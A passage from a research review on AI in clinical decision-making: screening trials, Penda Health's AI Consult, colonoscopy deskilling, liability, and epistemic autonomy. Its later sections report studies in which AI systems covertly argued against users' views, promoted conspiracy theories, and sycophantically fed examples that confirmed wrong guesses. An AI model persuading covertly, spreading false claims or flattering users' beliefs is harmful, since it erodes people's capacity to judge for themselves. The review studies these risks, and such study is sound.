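The simulation does explain how a fairly weak AI can be a useful critic. Working alone, the software was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. By the earlier arithmetic, a critic that is less accurate than the person will usually be wrong when the two disagree. The safety net gets around this partly by showing a warning only when the software is most confident. But most of its warnings were probably still wrong, since only 9% of those that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis. They were worth having because missing a cancer is much worse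 than giving a false warning. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a mammogram with a warning took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for one that the software left unclassified.

### AI as a reader that nobody consults

Breast screening programmes have also tried independent designs. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, added the AI as an extra reader after ordinary double reading, and the cases it flagged went to a further human review. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Because the two radiologists finished before the AI had any influence, these additional cancers are easier to attribute to the AI than those in PRAIM.

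In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The study compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the same women. According to a summary by Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. Replacing one of two human readers in this way saves about as much reading as MASAI's approach, without showing the remaining reader the AI's results.

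### A critic in Kenyan clinics

Outside radiology, the best-studied critic is AI Consult, a tool in the medical records software of Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. When the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. A green response appears as a tick, and a yellow one as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. A red response opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer can keep the original decision.

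AI Consult is thus a selective critic, but its alerts also recommend what to do instead. An earlier version required clinicians to press a button for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, randomly gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it. The comparison covered 39,579 visits. (The abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to the lower figure.) Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions that the paper reports:

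| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These reductions are useful, although the reviewers still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. The reviewers judged only what the clinicians had written down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better, especially in the history and examination category. Longer notes can't explain all of the improvement, since the reviewers also found fewer wrong medicines. But two physicians reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

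The colour indicated how likely a diagnosis was to be wrong. Diagnoses that ended on red were wrong 46% of the time, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. But the colour had no clear relation to the error rate for the choice of tests, so officers had little reason to trust a green tick there.

### Getting clinicians to respond

The critic had little effect in the first month. Treatment errors fell by 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%, and both drops could be due to chance. To see whether clinicians were responding to the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. It could also track this in the control group, where the software generated alerts but didn't display them. At the start, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

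Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues coached the others, managers explained the tool's purpose, and each clinician received their own rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. The larger reductions in the table come from this second period.

Korom and colleagues credit the active deployment, but Penda had also spent the first month improving the alerts and fixing slow responses, so the study can't separate the effects of persuasion from those of better software. It also has no group that received the coaching without the critic. Coaching clinicians on missed alerts amounts to coaching them on missed errors, and an ordinary audit of records might have provided some of the same benefit.

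Clinicians also seem to have learned what the critic would flag. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group. The drop could reflect better care, or notes that better match what the software checks for. Visits were also noticeably longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

Failing to act on a warning can have serious consequences. One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after several red alerts recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. A young adult with chest pain in the control group died after the software produced red alerts that clinicians could not see.

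### Whether patients did better

In Penda's routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost at once. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and tracked their patients for 14 days. The trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

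Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI Consult, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included the possibility of no effect. In absolute terms, the tool might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

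The trial did confirm that records improved, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. The two studies together suggest why better decisions on paper did not help patients more. In the first, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of ordinary visits, but in the second, treatment failed for only one patient in 50. Most of these errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, evidently don't make patients visibly worse within two weeks. Korom and colleagues even found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they felt they had been treated.

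The cases where a critic matters most may be too rare to noticeably affect the results of a trial of this size. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping to catch a child's condition that may need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. A few such cases among thousands of patients would hardly change the failure rate.

The officers' response to the alerts may also help explain the weak result. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which must include many where they had followed part of the advice. This time Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool. The trial also began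 four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

### AI against no AI

These studies all show whether a clinic should add AI to what it already does, but none compares a critic with a recommender on the same patients, and few studies anywhere do.

| Study | Design | Who received the AI | Compared with |
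|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Mostly recommender, with AI triage | Women chosen at random | Two radiologists without AI |
| PRAIM | Selective critic, with "normal" tags | Women whose radiologist chose to use it | Two radiologists without AI |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Independent | Every woman | Two radiologists without AI |
| AI Consult, both studies | Selective critic that suggests actions | Patients of clinicians chosen at random | Clinicians without AI |

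The gains in cancer detection (29% in MASAI, 17.6% in PRAIM and 4% in ScreenTrustCAD) are not a sound basis for ranking the designs, because the studies used different software in programmes that work differently. Without AI, German radiologists recalled about 38 women per 1,000 and MASAI's radiologists about 19, so the two groups already balanced missed cancers against false alarms differently. The vignette trials in the previous section did vary the order in which doctors saw the AI's advice, but only on written cases.

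Existing technology is enough to directly compare AI advice given before and after a clinician's own judgement. PRAIM's software rated about 7,100 mammograms as highly suspicious across the two groups. A screening programme could show radiologists the suspicious region immediately for a random half of such mammograms, and only after they had read the mammogram as normal for the other half. It could then count the cancers found, the false alarms and the time spent. Penda could run a similar trial by giving some clinicians a suggested diagnosis and treatment before they enter their own, and others an alert afterwards.

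## Effects on workers' skills, standing and liability

The studies in clinics and screening programmes mostly measured what happened to patients. Working with an AI for months may also affect the staff, and the best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor is looking, so it is an AI-first recommender. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did about half their examinations without it.

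The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

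With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, three points higher than without it in the same period. But the rate across all 1,382 examinations in that period was 24.0%, lower than before the software arrived, and a comparison within the later period alone leaves out this decline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors examining the control patients were also using AI on other patients.

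*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study, which has serious weaknesses. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain that the extra workload could explain the drop in detection. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may therefore have changed too. The later patients included more men, which should have raised detection, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the researchers could not check whether examinations had become more rushed, because they had no record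 of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The drop was also uneven. Detection by the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Detection by the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since more ordinary months often follow an unusually good three months. Doctors found as many advanced (more dangerous) adenomas as before, but these were too rare for a firm comparison.

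A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
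|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. This doesn't rule out deskilling, because the interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after the study began, and one might have expected them to improve in that time anyway.

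The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Either problem can lead to missed adenomas, but retraining won't help a doctor who knows how to look for them and has stopped looking carefully.

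van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply with the same title, offer a more favourable reading. They call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting polyps less and put their attention into other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. If so, detection with the software on should have risen above the old unaided rate, and it didn't. They also recommend regular periods of work with the AI off. But the Polish doctors already did 47% of their examinations without it, and those were the examinations that got worse.

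All of this evidence concerns a collaborative design. An AI critic might preserve skills better because the doctor has to search unaided before it responds. Budzyń and colleagues list cognitive forcing among the remedies worth testing, but they also cite an experiment with mammograms in which physicians detected less when they merely expected AI support. A doctor who knows that a critic will check the result also expects AI support, so adversarial designs may weaken attention too.

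### Beginners who learn from an AI

The Polish doctors risked losing skills they had built over decades. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) instead tested 576 medical students in China who had not yet learned to read scans. After a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, the students judged whether nodules in 30 lung scans were cancerous, which half of them were. The AI outlined each nodule and estimated the probability of cancer. On its own, it was correct on 83% of the scans.

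In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned students to see the AI's output in the workshop, while reading the 30 scans, both times or not at all. The second experiment tested what students could do without the AI, so everyone read the last 15 scans unaided. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans, and another had seen a simpler version of its output in the workshop.

| When students had the AI | One student | Three students voting | Three voting, if errors were independent |
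|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, all 30 scans** | | | |
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Scans only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Workshop and scans | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| **Second experiment, last 15 scans** | | | |
| Never | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| Workshop only | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| First 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% |

Students who had used the AI for 15 scans were ten points more accurate without it than students who had never used it. He and colleagues suggest that people can learn from an algorithm's labels much as algorithms learn from people's. Here a recommender improved beginners' unaided skill when they were tested straight afterwards, but nobody checked whether they still had the skill a month later.

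Accuracy alone also doesn't show the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching cancers. In the first experiment, students who had the AI only in the workshop raised fewer false alarms than those who never had it, but they caught about five percentage points fewer of the cancers, though this result was borderline. Students who had it only during the scans caught nine points fewer. In the second experiment, students who had used the AI on the first 15 scans later caught ten percentage points more of the cancers without it.

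The last two columns deal with a different worry. A second opinion is worth little if both people make the same mistakes, and people who all learn from one AI might do just that. He and colleagues simulated committees by drawing three students at random and taking the majority's answer. The gap between the last two columns is the accuracy that committees lost through shared mistakes. It was 6 points for students who never had the AI in the first experiment, 7 for those who had it only in the workshop, and 2 for those who used it on the scans. (The researchers also report a simple count of shared mistakes, which fell much further, but that count tends to fall whenever people make fewer mistakes of any kind.)

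Using the AI therefore didn't make the students' mistakes more alike. One reason may be that they rejected its wrong answers about two thirds of the time, so only a minority copied each error. An AI that people trust more could still lead them to make the same mistakes. The experiments had no group that answered first and then received criticism, which is how teachers usually correct students, so they can't show whether a critic would teach more than a recommender.

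### What annotators learned from a cautious AI

A recommender's settings may also affect skills. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so the faces could be blurred. A single missed face can reveal someone's identity, so the most important measure was recall, the share of faces the annotators boxed.

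One group of annotators worked without AI. The second had a "restrained" AI, which drew boxes around faces only where it was confident and so missed more of them. The third had a "zealous" AI, which also boxed doubtful cases and so made more false suggestions. Annotators could delete a false box in two clicks, but adding a missing one could mean adjusting it across many frames. Annotators took an average of 1.05 hours per 30-second video without AI, 0.91 with the restrained AI and 0.73 with the zealous one. The zealous-AI group also had higher recall than the restrained-AI group.

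After two to three weeks, everyone annotated another 12 videos without AI. The group that had worked with the restrained AI was now slower than both other groups, mainly because of its less experienced members. Its recall was also lower than the zealous group's, mainly because of its veterans. The researchers suspect that these annotators had come to accept the restrained AI's omissions as good enough, while the other group had learned from the zealous AI how many faces there were to find.

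This is a plausible warning about cautious recommenders, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The two AIs also used different software to follow faces from frame to frame, and the researchers had designed only the zealous one's for people to edit. They matched the groups on experience but did not report testing their speed before the AI arrived. The annotators earned an hourly wage, so slower work isn't necessarily less skilled work. (Veterans were slower than novices throughout, and the researchers think they simply knew what pace was acceptable.)

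The zealous group spent more of its time rejecting the AI's mistakes, so its members in effect acted as critics. They lost no speed when they returned to manual work. This gives some support to the reversed adversarial design, in which a person tests the AI's answer, although marking faces requires far less expertise than diagnosis.

### How colleagues rate a doctor who uses AI

A worker can keep every skill and still lose standing. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals read about a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. The doctor used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify a decision. These are the average ratings:

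| The doctor's use of AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 7) | Healthcare experience provided (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Clinicians gave lower skill ratings to doctors who used AI, but using it only as a check removed more than half of this penalty. This favours human-first and adversarial designs, in which the doctor visibly reaches a decision before the AI responds. The doctor who used AI only as a check still lost almost a full point, even though the clinicians considered AI moderately useful for making accurate assessments. Colleagues' opinions could affect a doctor's career, because patients often find specialists through referrals.

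The penalty may be smaller in a hospital that requires everyone to use the same critic, because using it would not distinguish one doctor from another. The experiment described a doctor who used AI but did not mention a hospital requirement to use it. The survey ran in August and September 2024, and Yang and colleagues expect attitudes to change as AI becomes more common. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list completed the survey, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

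These ratings come closer than anything else in the experiments to the epistemic harm that Malone and colleagues describe, because they measure how much others trust a worker's judgment. But the clinicians were not rating a doctor whom an AI had overruled or who had been required to defer to one. The lower ratings may also have been fair, since a doctor who relies mainly on AI gives colleagues less evidence of personal skill.

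### Overruling an AI that turns out to be right

An AI's output can become evidence against the worker who rejected it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain and one against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version without AI or to one of four versions with it. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had found the abnormality, but less so if they also learned the AI's error rates.

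The follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. Its 282 participants read about a patient with bleeding in the brain, which the AI flagged. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

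Nearly 75% of those who read the first version found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. With two readings, the figure was 52.9%, close to the 56.3% that AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives for a case without AI. The 56.3% presumably comes from the earlier experiment, because the follow-up had only two versions. AuntMinnie wrongly describes the radiologist in the first version as seeming to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, which this radiologist rejected.

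The second version resembles PRAIM's safety net in breast screening, which also prompts a second look. A selective critic may therefore be safer in court than an AI-first recommender for a radiologist who overrules a correct AI. The experiment can't show whether jurors cared about the order or just the extra reading, since a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag might have fared equally well with jurors. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too. The participants also only read about a case, whereas real jurors would hear lawyers and expert witnesses and reach a verdict together.

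Both kinds of design can leave a record of the disagreement, but the records mean different things. A devil's advocate objects to every decision, so a worker sued over one that went wrong could argue that it had also objected to the correct ones. A radiologist sued for rejecting one of PRAIM's warnings could point out that only 9% of the warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, the kind of error rate that made jurors more lenient in the first experiment. A record may also show an alert that the worker never saw, as may have happened in the Kenyan case of the infant who died.

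Fear of such records could lead people to defer to the AI against their own judgment. If PRAIM's radiologists had recalled every woman whose mammogram triggered a warning, they would have recalled 2,233 women instead of 541. Workers who defer in this way remain liable for decisions that the software in effect makes. A hospital could reduce the pressure to defer by agreeing to defend decisions that had a reasonable basis.

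### Alerts, rankings and time

People who receive too many alerts may start dismissing them without thinking, which clinicians call alert fatigue. The burden a selective critic creates depends on how often it issues an alert. PRAIM's viewer displayed a warning for fewer than one in 100 women in the AI group. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, red alerts appeared on the first check in more than a third of visits.

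Visits with AI Consult were also more than three minutes longer. An officer who saw patients back to back for eight hours would see about 29 instead of 37. Patients may have benefited from the extra time, but if the clinic expects the officer to see as many patients as before, the officer has to work longer or hurry.

PRAIM's radiologists dismissed about half of the warnings, and the Kenyan officers did not act on about a quarter of the red alerts that experts reviewed, but neither figure measures fatigue. Most of PRAIM's warnings were false alarms, so rejecting many of them was reasonable. The Kenyan alerts were mostly sound, so fatigue is a more likely explanation there, but officers may also have lacked time or known something about the patient that was missing from the record. A better test would be whether the same person becomes more likely to dismiss equally good alerts over several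 weeks.

Recommenders can be tiring too. Pedersen and colleagues report that some endoscopists found the detection software's sound signal especially disturbing, and that false markings on the screen can be exhausting. That software analyzed a moving image many times a minute, so it had more chances to interrupt than a critic that responds once to a finished decision.

An employer can also use a critic's alerts to score staff. Penda ranked clinicians by their unresolved red alerts, which may have been good for patients but measured clinicians' performance by their agreement with the software. A clinician who correctly rejected a bad alert would rank below one who accepted every alert. Penda could avoid this by having a colleague review a sample of the rejected alerts and counting only those the clinician should have accepted. The harm comes from the ranking rather than the adversarial design,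 since a hospital could also rank staff by how often they depart from a recommender's answers.

Workers' preferences are hard to infer from short surveys. The video annotators said AI made the task easier while they were using it. After they had also done the task by hand, they preferred the manual method in several respects, even though both AI groups had been faster and more accurate with AI. The researchers suspect that people may favour whichever method they used last. Or the annotators, who earned the same either way, may have preferred doing the work themselves to correcting the AI's.

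### Measuring epistemic harm

Malone and colleagues' central claim is that adversarial design protects workers from epistemic harm, and they call for research into where workers already suffer it. The claim remains untested, because none of these studies ran a critic and a recommender in the same workplace and compared how much others trusted the workers.

A study testing this claim has to measure both how much trust workers receive and how good their judgment is, so asking them whether they feel respected would not be enough. In the earlier example, a nurse and an AI disagreed about 15 patients, and the nurse was right about five. A manager who thinks the nurse is right in only one of 15 such disputes underrates the nurse. The hospital could follow the AI every time without the manager underrating the nurse, as long as the manager recognizes that the nurse is right in five.

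A hospital group could randomly give some wards a critic and others a recommender, using the same model for both. After a few months, researchers could ask managers and colleagues to estimate how often each nurse is right when disagreeing with the AI, and compare the estimates with patients' outcomes. They could also record which decisions nurses may still make without the AI's agreement, and whether doctors have the same freedom. If nurses with the critic were underrated at least as much as the others and had no more discretion, the main argument that adversarial design protects workers would fail.

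## Effects on people's capacity to judge for themselves

Epistemic harm depends on how much other people trust a worker's judgment, but even a fully trusted worker can lose epistemic autonomy, the capacity to judge for oneself. For example, a nurse whom everyone trusts has lost it if they do little more than repeat the AI's answers.

### What epistemic autonomy requires

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, study autonomy within a single field of skill, such as radiology, because people can lose it there and keep it everywhere else. They divide it into skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in the field, and authentic value-formation, the capacity to form values and preferences about the field that are one's own. A radiologist needs competence to tell whether a shadow is a tumour, and authentic values to decide how many needless biopsies are worth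 accepting to catch one more cancer.

Competence includes knowing when to doubt a result. Radiologists can see when a patient in an MRI scanner fails to hold their breath, so they know the image will be unreliable. AI systems rarely give such warnings, which makes it hard to tell which of their answers need checking. Buijsman and colleagues think that people must also at least be able to notice when their values have shifted. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a biased AI assistant. The writers' opinions moved towards the assistant's, but only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it contradicted that view.

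Autonomy in this sense is different from feeling in control, which Ma and colleagues' participants rated. It is also different from having the final say, since a doctor with that power can approve every recommendation without reading it. Disagreeing with the AI doesn't prove autonomy either, because people can disagree for bad reasons.

Suppose an AI correctly recommends a biopsy for a shadow on an X-ray. One doctor refuses out of pride. Another compares the X-ray with last year's, sees that the shadow has grown, and orders the biopsy. The second doctor shows more autonomy, even though the first looks more independent, because the second would have rejected the biopsy if the shadow had not grown, while the first would have refused whatever the X-rays showed.

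A proud doctor who misreads a film one day may still be able to read it correctly, so a single decision is little evidence of a person's capacity. Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance don't measure capacity either, because they depend only on whether the final answer was right. A better test would give people sound and unsound arguments for the same answer and measure how much more often they accept the sound ones.

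A harder case is a doctor who accepts the AI's recommendation without looking at the film, because the AI has a better record than the doctor on films of this kind. This can be a reasoned decision, like trusting a blood test. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless, such as the decline in mental arithmetic since people began to use calculators. But a calculator almost never fails, and its serious failures are easy to spot. A doctor who defers to an AI has to notice when a film is unlike the ones its record is based on, and the AI usually won't point this out.

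### How criticism can help people reason

An objection can provide the missing warning. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a conclusion or its source. One of their examples is NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted to them. Its score counts painkillers the patient bought for a pet, so a note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to discount the score. A critic can also give the doctor a reason to doubt their own conclusion, by pointing to something specific that the doctor can check. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how well such warnings work.

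The best experimental evidence comes from a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). The 557 participants were told that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, but many people assume that the numbers must increase by two. Participants made three guesses in all, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received further sequences from an AI.

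The researchers first worked out what a perfect reasoner would do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing an example *d* is:

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

If the AI draws its examples from the true rule, the person's belief moves towards the truth. If it instead picks examples that fit the person's guess, the person becomes surer of that guess, right or wrong. Suppose the true rule is "any three even numbers", and the AI shows 8-10-12 to someone who guessed "even numbers increasing by two". With even numbers up to 100, only 48 sequences fit the guess, while 125,000 fit the true rule. If the person believes the AI picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, whatever it is, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times likelier under the guess than under the true rule. The person becomes surer of the wrong rule by reasoning correctly from a sample that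 the AI has biased.

| What the AI showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the default chatbot, GPT-5.1, chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The AI that contradicted people's guesses, much like a devil's advocate, did better than the default chatbot. But the AI that ignored their guesses did about twice as well as the one that contradicted them. With about 100 people in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although more people dropped out of the group whose AI ignored their guesses before giving a final confidence rating.

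The likely reason is that a counterexample aimed at one guess may not rule out similar guesses. If the guess is "increases by 2", the AI might show 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still fits "increases by equal steps". A random sequence such as 40-6-12 eliminates many wrong rules at once. For a doctor, this favours an analyser that collects its evidence without knowing the doctor's diagnosis over a critic that only argues against that diagnosis. However, the puzzle is abstract, and a doctor's first guess is usually better informed than a guess about 2-4-6.

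### When the critic is too persuasive

The same ability to argue can also lead people away from a correct answer. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the persuaders were AI systems and several groups of people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each persuader moved them, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

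| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. With the limits on, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

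Persuasion does not by itself reduce autonomy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes it from manipulation because persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. The doctor who ordered the biopsy after comparing the films was persuaded in this sense. Worryingly, participants seemed unable to tell good reasons from bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and that people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. These are correlations, but they suggest that people responded more to how much the AI told them than to whether it was true.

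In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

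These results suggest a risk in using AI devil's advocates, which have to argue against correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when a single AI adviser argued against it. Requiring a devil's advocate to use only accurate information would help, but selected facts can still mislead. A hospital could also limit it to one short objection that the doctor can check against the patient's record. This would leave out some useful information but give the doctor time to think.

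Doctors may be better at spotting bad arguments about a patient than the public is at spotting them about policy. Still, at least one of the specialists who used PULSE, the system for rare diseases, must have abandoned several correct diagnoses. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but a doctor would have acted on the diagnosis long before then.

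### Persuasion in everyday use

An AI that argues with people during ordinary work may have much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

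| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never saw an argument about basic income. But even among people who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings for such an argument were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

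Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. However, an AI critic used at work already has a chance to persuade, because it responds to the decision in front of the doctor, who may have to read its objection before continuing. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison, although daily users may learn to discount the critic's objections.

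The open conversation also shows that people can be persuaded even when they know the AI may be trying to persuade them. Participants rated the open persuader as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than the AI in an unrelated chat, and many changed their minds anyway. Covert persuasion persuaded people less, but it is the more serious threat to autonomy under Buijsman and colleagues' condition that people must be able to notice a shift in their values. A hospital should therefore tell doctors when it has instructed the software to argue, but it can't assume that telling them will protect their judgment.

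### When people challenge the AI

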